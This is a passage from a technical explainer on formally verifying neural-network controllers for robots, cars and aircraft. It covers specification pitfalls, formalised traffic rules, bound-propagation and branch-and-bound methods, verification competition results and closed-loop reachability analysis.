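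Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby call it "not an exact science". Each remedy can also bring new hazards, so engineers repeat the analysis as the design changes. If they add a fire suppression system, for example, they have to consider how it might fail. Published lists of dangerous situations help. ISO 34502, an international standard, describes critical scenarios for automated driving, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a common template to write formulas for the motorway scenarios in which other traffic disturbs the car. A reviewer could compare the cruise-control specification with such a list and quickly see how many situations the specification omits.

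Bounds can also be too narrow, sometimes because a tool could not manage wider ones. A quadrotor benchmark in the competition allows three position and three velocity variables to start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach, one of the four tools, could not prove the property for these ranges, but could when they ran from −0.004 to 0.004. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) offers a way to measure the loss. It multiplies the widths of all the permitted ranges to get a volume, and compares the verified volume with that of the whole operating domain. Each of the quadrotor's six ranges shrank to a hundredth of its width, so the proof covers one trillionth of the starting states. The sentence "JuliaReach verified the quadrotor for a smaller initial set" is true, but few readers would guess how much smaller. (Two other tools verified the full ranges.)

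Some specifications are too easy to satisfy. The robot's property, G(d ≥ 0.5), holds for a robot with a dead battery. To rule this out, the engineer can add a goal:

G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,2] (d ≤ 0.6).

The one-neuron robot passes, since even from 2 metres it gets within 0.6 metres of the wall in four decisions, or 2 seconds. Such tasks are often specified as reach-and-avoid, which *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) describes as staying in a safe region until the robot reaches the goal region. A robot that gets to 0.6 metres and then drives into the wall would satisfy this description, because it stayed safe until it reached the goal. The formula above forbids that, because its G part still applies after the robot reaches the goal.

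Published specifications can also contain simple errors. The competition report gives VerticalCAS's advisories in feet per second when the unit should be feet per minute, so "climb at least 1500 ft/s" would require an airliner to climb at about 1,000 miles an hour. The report also states that the time until the aircraft meet falls by one each second, but its equation adds one. The tools' plots show the time decreasing correctly, so the verdicts seem unaffected, but a newcomer who implemented the report as written would verify the wrong system. Sasaki and colleagues note that the benchmarks' specifications are still plain text files, and suggest a standard format that sets out the starting states and the property explicitly.

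Reviewers can catch slips like these by reading. Other faults appear only when someone tries to break the specification. One easy way is to look for a bad system that satisfies it, such as the parked robot or the cruise control that never brakes. Another is fuzz testing, which runs a system on many deliberately varied inputs and events. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applies fuzz testing to drones to find hazards that arise when the application, the flight controller and the human operator work from different assumptions. A proof about one of these components would rely on that component's assumptions, so it could succeed even if the combined system fails.

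### Can anyone formalise "drive safely"?

A common objection is that the most important instructions are too vague to express mathematically, and traffic law seems to support this. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. But as Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, it does not clearly define how large that distance is.

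Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, reply that the vagueness has a practical cause. Courts have to judge cases with little evidence, so legislators avoid exact numbers, whereas an automated car records the traffic around it and can apply exact rules. They formalised rules for German motorways in four steps. They collected the relevant laws and court decisions, and restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. They then defined the building blocks, such as "in the same lane", and finally combined these into a formula. Slightly simplified, the rule on distance is

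G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance),

where ⇒ means "if … then". The safe distance is one that avoids a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. The exception covers a car that has just squeezed in, after which the automated car has a set time to restore the gap. Without it, any driver could put the automated car in breach of the law by changing lanes. Other rules forbid stopping outside congestion, braking abruptly without reason, and driving so slowly that it impedes traffic, so a car cannot comply by parking on the motorway. Maierhofer and colleagues also ran their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 real vehicles, a sensible precaution, since a rule that condemned most ordinary driving would probably be a bad translation of the law.

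The choice of formula affects which driving counts as safe. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026), in *MakSafe*, formalise a different rule, that a car must stay at least 2 seconds from a collision with the vehicle in front. In their example, a car travelling at 5 m/s approaches a fork. On the right branch, a car 5.5 metres ahead is travelling at 2 m/s, so they would collide in about 1.8 seconds and the branch fails. On the left, a car at the same distance is also travelling at 5 m/s, so the gap stays constant and the branch passes. The check assumes that other cars hold their current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only under this forecast. Two cars driving a metre apart, both at 30 m/s, would also pass this check, but they would rightly fail the German safe-distance rule.

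Translating legal language into formal logic is still laborious. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had the language model GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into a logic programming language. Their best method made the model describe the traffic scene before writing any logic, and it got 15 of the 20 right. Much of the difficulty comes from unstated assumptions in the rules. For example, a ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid line assumes that the line separates opposing traffic, and it does not ban overtaking in general. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and would probably do better, but even one mistranslated rule in a specification can lead to the wrong behaviour being certified, so lawyers need to check the result. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and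 Althoff list nine earlier formalisations of traffic rules, only two of which drew on court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

*No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an automated car's traffic rules should be stated explicitly in one place, instead of being left implicit across its software, and that formal methods should ensure that the car obeys them. This is a good but partial answer to the objection. Nobody has formalised "drive safely" as a whole, but engineers and lawyers have formalised many of its component rules, and they can argue about each one before the car is on the road.

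Some of the vagueness remains in the numbers that somebody has to choose. The German motorway rules limit a car's speed so that it can avoid vehicles beyond its field of view. A similar rule for the street in Santa Monica would have to cover children hidden behind stopped cars. No speed above zero is safe if the environment model includes children who run out at any moment and at any distance. If the model includes children only at crossings, 17 mph may be acceptable, but the proof would not have covered the child whom the Waymo car hit.

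## Checking the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs

The simplest claims about a decision model concern only the network's outputs, for example that the robot never commands more than 2 m/s when the gap is between 1 and 2 metres. An open-loop check can settle them. Li and colleagues put such claims in a standard form:

F(x) > 0 for every x in B.

Here x is the list of inputs, B is a box (a permitted range for each input), and F is the safety margin. For the robot, F is 2 minus the commanded speed.

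A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main methods. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

with x between −1 and 1, and let the claim be that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is just the size of x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1 and the claim is true. A tool has to establish this from the weights.

### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a computer can quickly find the largest output over the input range. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 neurons, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

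Many patterns never occur. In the example, the two neurons cannot both be on, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. But Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result implies that no known method can always quickly find the patterns that matter.

One of the test sets that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles, called 3-SAT, ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

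ReLU(C − A − B)

then outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs add up to zero exactly when every condition holds. Two more neurons per letter can rule out fractions, since ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A tool that decides whether this network can reach zero has solved the puzzle, so a tool that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that.

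This is a statement about the worst case. Four of the competition's tools solved all 100 puzzles in the set, some of which had as many as 100 letters.

### Exact encodings

An SMT solver, the kind of program that Ul Ain and colleagues used for their drone, can take a network as a list of conditions. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z ≤ 0 and r = 0).

The engineer adds the permitted inputs and the opposite of the claim, here y > 1.5. The solver then searches for a counterexample, as it did for the drone. Reluplex works this way, but reduces the work by letting a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairing them later. It considers the on and off cases separately only when the repairs keep failing.

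Mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation with yes-or-no choices, uses a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the conditions are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

With s = 1 they force r = z, and with s = 0 they force r = 0. For the example, the program finds that the largest possible y is 1, so the claim is verified.

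Both encodings are exact but can take a very long time to solve. Li and colleagues say they scale poorly partly because the solvers make limited use of graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, still uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

### Intervals

The simplest form of bound propagation takes much less computation. It gives up exactness and passes bounds through the network layer by layer. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. Because the upper bound of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.5, the result is "unknown".

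The calculation is sound but too pessimistic. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, which requires x = 1 for one and x = −1 for the other. Intervals lose the information that both neurons have the same input.

### Straight lines around each neuron

Linear relaxation keeps that information by trapping each neuron between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

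α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. (It is also what the mixed-integer conditions give if s may be a fraction.) A neuron that stays on or off throughout the box needs no such approximation, because its graph there is already a straight line.

A method called CROWN substitutes these lines into one another, from the last layer back to the first, until only the inputs are left. The result is a guarantee of the form F(x) ≥ c·x + b. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the whole box is easy to compute. Each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest permitted value lᵢ, and each with a negative coefficient takes its highest, uᵢ:

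minimum = b + Σᵢ [max(cᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + min(cᵢ, 0)·uᵢ].

If this is above zero, the claim is verified.

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Added together, the x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the verdict is "verified".

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice can determine whether a claim is verified. Suppose the claim is that y never falls below −0.5. Slopes of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second give y ≥ x. Since x can be as low as −1, the verdict is "unknown". Equal slopes give y ≥ αx − αx = 0, which verifies the claim. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to make the bound as tight as it can, and the α in α,β-CROWN refers to this adjustment.

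Some relaxations are tighter still because they keep track of products. For any z, let p = ReLU(z) and q = ReLU(−z). Then p − q = z and p·q = 0. In the example y = p + q, so

y² = (p − q)² + 4pq = x² ≤ 1.

Semidefinite relaxations treat each product of two neurons' outputs as a new variable and link all of these variables through a matrix condition. A verification method introduced in 2026 uses a doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires that no product be negative. This requirement is valid because p and q are never negative. The relaxations become large, since a network with 300 neurons has about 45,000 such products, and Li and colleagues list semidefinite programming among the methods that scale poorly.

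### Splitting what remains undecided

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can use branch and bound, which cuts the box into pieces and bounds each piece again. In the example, a cut at x = 0 is enough even with interval bounds. The first neuron is off to the left of zero and the second is off to the right, and y is at most 1 on both sides.

The robot with the spike between 1.5002 and 1.5008 metres is a better test. The claim to check is that it never commands more than 2 m/s for gaps from 1 to 2 metres. Over that whole range, intervals give an upper bound of about 9,990 m/s on the commanded speed. Linear relaxation with the best slope gives about 5,000 m/s, which is no more useful.

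Now suppose a tool using linear relaxation repeatedly halves whichever piece is still undecided, and also runs the network at that piece's midpoint. After the first cut, at 1.5 metres, the tool can verify the left half, because the three neurons that make the spike are off there. Each further cut lets it verify a piece of the right half in which all three neurons are on and cancel out. After ten cuts, ten of the eleven pieces are verified, and the last runs from 1.5 metres to just under 1.501. At its midpoint, 1.50049 metres, the robot commands 3.9 m/s. The tool returns "falsified", with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

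Halving each input's range works when there are few inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Tools for such networks split neurons instead, handling the case where a chosen neuron is on separately from the case where it is off. Each case adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, which α,β-CROWN uses through a multiplier, β. To prove that F is positive wherever z ≥ 0, it is enough to find some β ≥ 0 for which F − β·z is positive over the whole box. The tool adjusts β as it adjusts the slopes. Once a ReLU network has no undecided neurons left, the problem is linear, so with enough time this procedure always reaches a verdict.

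Much recent work aims to reduce the number of pieces. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that cuts away parts of a piece already proved safe. In one control application, it more than halved the size of the problem and the running time.

### What tightness costs

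The table compares the methods for a network with L layers of n neurons each. The third column gives rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Bound on y in the example | Work | Always reaches a verdict in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact encoding | 1 | Up to 2ᴸⁿ cases | Yes |
| Intervals | 2 | L·n² multiplications | No |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | L²·n³ multiplications | No |
| Linear relaxation with splitting of neurons | 1 | L²·n³ per piece, up to 2ᴸⁿ pieces | Yes |

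For six layers of 50 neurons, intervals take about 15,000 multiplications and linear relaxation takes a few million. Intervals can still require more computation overall if they leave more pieces to check. Between 1.501 and 2 metres, all of the spiked robot's neurons are on, and linear relaxation proves the limit of 2 m/s in a single pass. Intervals would need nearly 14,000 pieces for the same range, even with the cuts in the best places.

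### ACAS Xu, then and now

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 come from a prototype of the ACAS Xu system. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

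Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 claims. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

In the 2026 competition, each claim had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all 186 claims, proving 139 and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds per claim, although one hard claim took 13. Faster hardware explains only part of this progress, since nnenum, a tool that used no graphics processor, also proved all 139 true claims within the limit.

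Results on ACAS Xu also show how much relaxation and splitting each contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true claims. Agate, which splits the inputs but uses only intervals, proved 85. α,β-CROWN combines splitting with linear relaxation and proved all 139. The comparison is rough, since Agate is an early version and the tools ran on different machines.

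Developers have had nine years to tune their tools to these particular claims. The Relusplitter benchmark partly controls for this by rewriting networks, some of them from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN and one other tool still solved all 120 of its problems, while SuperSimple solved 52.

### What the competition's tools can solve

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The heavy penalty makes sense because a false "verified" is much worse than an "unknown".

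In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 problems in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

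α,β-CROWN is the obvious tool to try first. In the 2026 competition, it solved the most problems, or tied for the most, on 22 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. The choice used to be harder. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading tools complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum solved many problems that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa.

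The competition's networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify, as this selection of α,β-CROWN's 2026 results shows.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region that each claim covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire state space | 12 of 12 |
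| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The largest network was easier for α,β-CROWN to verify than the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that transformers multiply variables together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another is that the benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple linear relaxation could already handle. Difficulty also depends on the input region. If only one pixel changes, most neurons stay on or stay off, leaving few cases to check.

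For a controller, the first two rows matter most. They show that proofs over large parts of the operating domain are practical for small networks with a handful of inputs. Figure's humanoid controller, however, has 10 million parameters, and the VGGNet16 result doesn't show that anyone could verify it over every posture and movement of the robot.

### Proofs around sample points

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, the claim that if the network classifies a particular image correctly, it still does so when every pixel changes by up to some small amount. According to the designers' description of Cersyve, reprinted by Ladner and colleagues, most existing benchmarks cover only small regions around data samples or part of the state space, whereas a safety certificate for a controller must hold everywhere.

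The same point applies even to very simple machines. Suppose that, instead of testing the spiked robot at 1,001 starting gaps a millimetre apart, an engineer proves that its command barely changes within a tenth of a millimetre of each gap. All 1,001 proofs succeed, but they cover only about a fifth of the range, and the spike lies in the rest. With five inputs and equally fine spacing in each, the same kind of proof would need about 10¹⁵ sample points and cover only 0.03% of the combined input range.

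The regions in the benchmarks can also be tiny. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, includes claims about what a network recognises when its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger regions quickly come to need a lot of computing time. Konstantin Kaulen checked six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each and giving α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. The roughly 5% of checks that ran out of time used nearly five weeks of computing. The most provably robust of the six classified 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness for only 66%.

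A network can also be robust without being correct. If it outputs a speed of 3 m/s at every distance from the wall, it is perfectly robust because its output never changes, but it will drive the robot into the wall.

These proofs are still useful. Nobody can write a formula that defines which images show a pedestrian, and "the answer must not change when the image barely does" is one of the few requirements that can be stated precisely. Trying to prove it can also reveal a real fault, when a network changes its answer over a difference nobody can see. But robustness around samples is evidence about sensitivity to small changes, not evidence that a machine keeps within its limits.

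### When checking the outputs is enough

An open-loop check is sufficient when the safety limit applies to the network's output itself. If a motor must never receive a command above 2 m/s, a successful check proves that the network won't send one for any input in the tested range, regardless of how the machine responds to its commands. It is also sensible to put a simple limiter after the network, because a limiter is easier to verify than the network.

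It can also be sufficient when somebody can work out from the plant what each single decision must satisfy. The wall robot's next gap is d − 0.5 · speed, and it must be at least 0.5 metres. So the robot is safe if, at every gap it can reach,

speed ≤ 2 · (d − 0.5).

The robot never reverses, so the gap never grows, and the claim only needs checking for gaps from 0.5 to 2 metres. The one-neuron network passes because it commands a speed of d − 0.5, half of what the rule allows. The altered network from the comparison of explanations, which speeds up close to the wall, fails because at 0.65 metres it commands 0.65 m/s and the rule allows only 0.3. A permitted command always leads to another gap where the rule applies, so checking single outputs is enough to prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely. Barrier conditions extend this idea to more complicated machines.

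Finding the rule is the hard part, though it was easy here because the robot reaches any speed instantly, so one command determines the next gap. A car's brakes take time to act, and whether the car keeps its distance depends on its speed, the car ahead and a long series of commands. The ACAS Xu proofs have the same limitation, because they show that the networks give sensible advice in particular situations but not that two aircraft following that advice will avoid colliding.

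## Checking controller and machine together over a fixed time

Checking a limit that depends on a long series of commands calls for reachability analysis, which covers every possible run of the closed loop at once. It computes the reachable set for each moment up to a chosen time and compares that set with the specification.

### One step, repeated

The calculation is a loop:

1. Enclose the permitted starting states in a set, such as a box.
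2. Bound the network's commands over the whole set, as in an open-loop check.
3. Move the set through the plant's equations to the next decision, allowing for every command within the bounds.
4. Compare all the states it passes through with the unsafe region.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set, and stop at the time horizon.

Exact sets soon become too complicated to compute. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), their complexity grows with the number of undecided neurons, which depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. Tools therefore compute over-approximations. Li and colleagues build theirs by repeating a single sound step, meaning that if the set at one decision contains every possible state, so does the set at the next.

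Step 3 has to cover the time between decisions, because a car could clip an obstacle and pass it before the next command. Most controllers hold each command until they issue a new one. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) represents this by adding the command to the plant's state as an extra variable that stays constant until the next decision.

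The comparison in step 4 depends on the property being checked. For a safety limit, no part of the set may touch the unsafe region, while for a goal, the whole set must end up inside the goal region. Verifying a goal can require a very precise calculation. In one benchmark, a simple car model reaches its target only at the last moment of a ten-second run, so the tool JuliaReach evaluated its set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last short interval.

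To change a result from "unknown" to "falsified", tools also search for counterexamples by simulation. Simulated runs contain small numerical errors, so a run that appears to cross a limit may not actually do so. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool CORA therefore computes a guaranteed enclosure around each run that appears to violate the specification.

### Why the errors grow

The robot that rolls towards a wall shows how a sound calculation can still fail. From a starting gap d of 1 to 2 metres, it commands a speed of d − 0.5, or 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and holds it for half a second. If a tool treats the speed as independent of the gap, the smallest next gap combines the closest start with the highest speed, and the largest combines the farthest start with the lowest speed:

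1 − 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.25 and 2 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.75.

The limit is 0.5 metres, so the verdict is "unknown". But the robot never moves at 1.5 m/s from 1 metre away, because the network commands that speed only at 2 metres. Putting the network's formula into the plant's equation keeps the link between gap and speed:

d − 0.5 · (d − 0.5) = 0.5 · d + 0.25.

This runs from 0.75 to 1.25 metres, which is the exact answer.

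Splitting the starting range also works, at least for one step. From 1 to 1.5 metres the speed is at most 1 m/s, so the next gap is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 metres. From 1.5 to 2 metres the speed is at most 1.5 m/s, so the next gap is at least 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 metres. Both halves stay within the limit, so the verdict is "verified". The same two pieces are not enough at the second decision, because the first now runs from 0.5 to 1.25 metres, and again treating speed and gap as independent allows a gap of 0.125 metres.

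| Decision | True range of the gap (m) | Range from intervals, without splitting (m) | Pieces that intervals need to verify every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.63 to 0.88 | −0.38 to 1.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.56 to 0.69 | −1.00 to 1.75 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.53 to 0.59 | −1.63 to 1.75 | 45 |

The number of pieces needed roughly triples with each decision, because the interval calculation makes a piece 1.5 times as wide at every step while the distance from its centre to the half-metre line halves. Five seconds of driving, or ten decisions, would take more than 32,000 pieces, even with the cuts in the best places. The calculation gets worse even though the robot itself gets steadily safer, in the sense that its possible positions draw closer together.

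Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of the same quantity as if it could vary separately, which Evans and Armellin (2026) call the dependency problem in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. They also describe the wrapping effect, which appears when a machine has two or more state variables. If x and y are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, the possible states form a diagonal line, but intervals enclose them in a square.

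The competition's cart on a spring shows how much wrapping can inflate the computed ranges over time. On a graph of the cart's velocity against its position, the spring makes every state circle the centre at about 57 degrees per second. The starting ranges for position and velocity are each 0.1 wide, so the starting states form a square that turns as they circle. Leaving aside the small push from a weight that swings inside the cart, the true ranges never exceed about 0.14. But a tool that drew a new upright box around the turned one at each one-second decision would make it 1.38 times as wide each time. The box would outgrow the specification's permitted range of 4 in the twelfth second and be about 64 wide after 20 seconds.

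Practical tools do better than this but still accumulate errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares NNV, a popular set-based tool, with a method that works on a fixed grid of states and therefore doesn't pass sets from one step to the next. NNV's results were 1.9 to 3.2 times more conservative, and the ratio grew as the errors built up.

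### What each kind of set keeps

The remedy for both problems is a better description of the set. A zonotope writes every variable as a centre plus multiples of shared factors, each between −1 and 1. The robot's starting gap becomes 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is such a factor. Its speed is then 1 + 0.5e, and its next gap is

(1.5 + 0.5e) − 0.5 · (1 + 0.5e) = 1 + 0.25e,

which again gives exactly 0.75 to 1.25 metres. Because gap and speed share the factor e, most of the variation cancels. A zonotope can also turn without growing, so the spring alone causes no wrapping.

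Undecided neurons still cause errors. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, a zonotope represents the band between its two straight lines as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is a new factor that stands for the error. Every undecided neuron adds a new factor at every decision, so tools have to merge factors to keep the calculation manageable, and merging loses some of the links.

A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of factors. Suppose a more realistic robot loses power when it has just reached its commanded speed v, and slows by 1 m/s every second. It rolls another v²/2 metres, so its final gap is

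(1.5 + 0.5e) − (1 + 0.5e)²/2 = 1 − 0.125e².

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and a remainder, an interval that must contain the polynomial's error. It suits plants whose equations involve sines and other smooth functions. For angles up to half a radian, for example, sin x equals x − x³/6 plus an error between −0.0003 and 0.0003.

| Set | What it keeps | What it loses | Final gap of the robot that loses power (m) |
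|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | The range of each variable | All links between variables | −0.125 to 1.875 |
| Zonotope | Linear links | Curved links | 0.9375 − 0.0625e₂ |
| Polynomial zonotope | Links through powers and products | Whatever the tool merges or approximates to keep the formula short | 1 − 0.125e² |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and time | The links inside the remainder | 1 − 0.125e², with no remainder |

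Intervals cannot rule out that the robot hits the wall. The other three descriptions all put the final gap between 0.875 and 1 metre. However, the zonotope's formula no longer contains e, so it no longer shows how the final gap depends on the starting gap, and a later step could not use that dependence.

More detailed descriptions take more computation. Ladner and Althoff, in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, find that linear descriptions are often too loose and that nonlinear ones quickly become infeasible in deep networks. Their method automatically adjusts the balance between precision and computation. When the remainders in a Taylor model grow large, the calculation degenerates into interval arithmetic and errors accumulate quickly, as *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) explains. A common countermeasure,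 shrink wrapping, replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has a smaller remainder.

Even the best description of the plant is of little use if the analysis loses track of how the network's outputs depend on the plant's state. Early tools often combined one program for the network with another for the plant. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), such combinations lose dependencies whenever they switch between programs. The first calculation for the robot had this problem, because the speed bounds were correct but no longer linked to the gap. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) attributes its tight results to preserving these dependencies. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, feeds the network's linear bounds into the plant's Taylor models as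 formulas.

### Several decisions at once

Splitting the starting set works with any of these descriptions, but each extra state variable multiplies the number of pieces, as each extra input does for a network.

It is also possible to bound several decisions together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step calculation concrete and the combined one symbolic. For the robot, the symbolic calculation gives the gap after k decisions as 0.5 + (d − 0.5)/2ᵏ. It uses no intermediate sets, so no error accumulates. With a real network, the symbolic calculation has to analyse k copies of the network and plant at once, which is very difficult over long horizons.

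*Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) presents a compromise called CARV. CARV refines the calculation only where this helps show that the machine meets its safety limits, and it caps the number of decisions in any symbolic step. The table gives its results on three simulated machines.

| Machine | State variables | Splitting the start | All decisions at once | Concrete and symbolic steps on a fixed schedule | CARV |
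|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | Verified, 21 s | Verified, 29 s | Not verified, 2 s | Verified, 3 s |
| Ground robot | 3 | Verified, 540 s | Not verified | Not verified, 10 s | Verified, 9 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified, 35 s | Verified, 32 s |

CARV and the fixed schedule took about the same time on the two larger machines, but only CARV verified them. Where a tool uses computation seems to matter more than how much it uses. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from only three examples, all chosen by the method's developer.

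### What the tools managed in 2026

This year's ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers compared four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. All four verified the cruise control benchmark, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Immrax was the fastest, but it assumes continuous control, which reverses the verdict on one pendulum benchmark. The table compares the other three tools on selected problems.

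| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, staying in bounds | 4 | 20 | Verified, 9 s | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Falsified, 7 s | Falsified, 6 s | Falsified, 2 s |
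| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 500 | Verified from a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 benchmark problems as specified, CORA settled 20 and JuliaReach 15. No tool was best on every problem. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces, while CORA got no answer. So an engineer whose first tool returns "unknown" should try a second before changing the controller.

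Counterexamples were easy to find. JuliaReach falsified the airplane benchmark by starting every variable at its highest permitted value, from which the airplane leaves its permitted range within seven decisions. A violation of a second double-pendulum specification also starts with all variables at their highest. Corners of the starting range, where every variable is at an extreme, are an obvious place to look first, although faults can also lie in the middle of a range, as with the spiked robot.

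CartPole is hard to verify mainly because its controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds. A claim about ten seconds of operation therefore covers 500 decisions, and each one can add error. Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the high decision frequency is the cause. CORA could verify CartPole only after each of the four starting ranges was reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting set.

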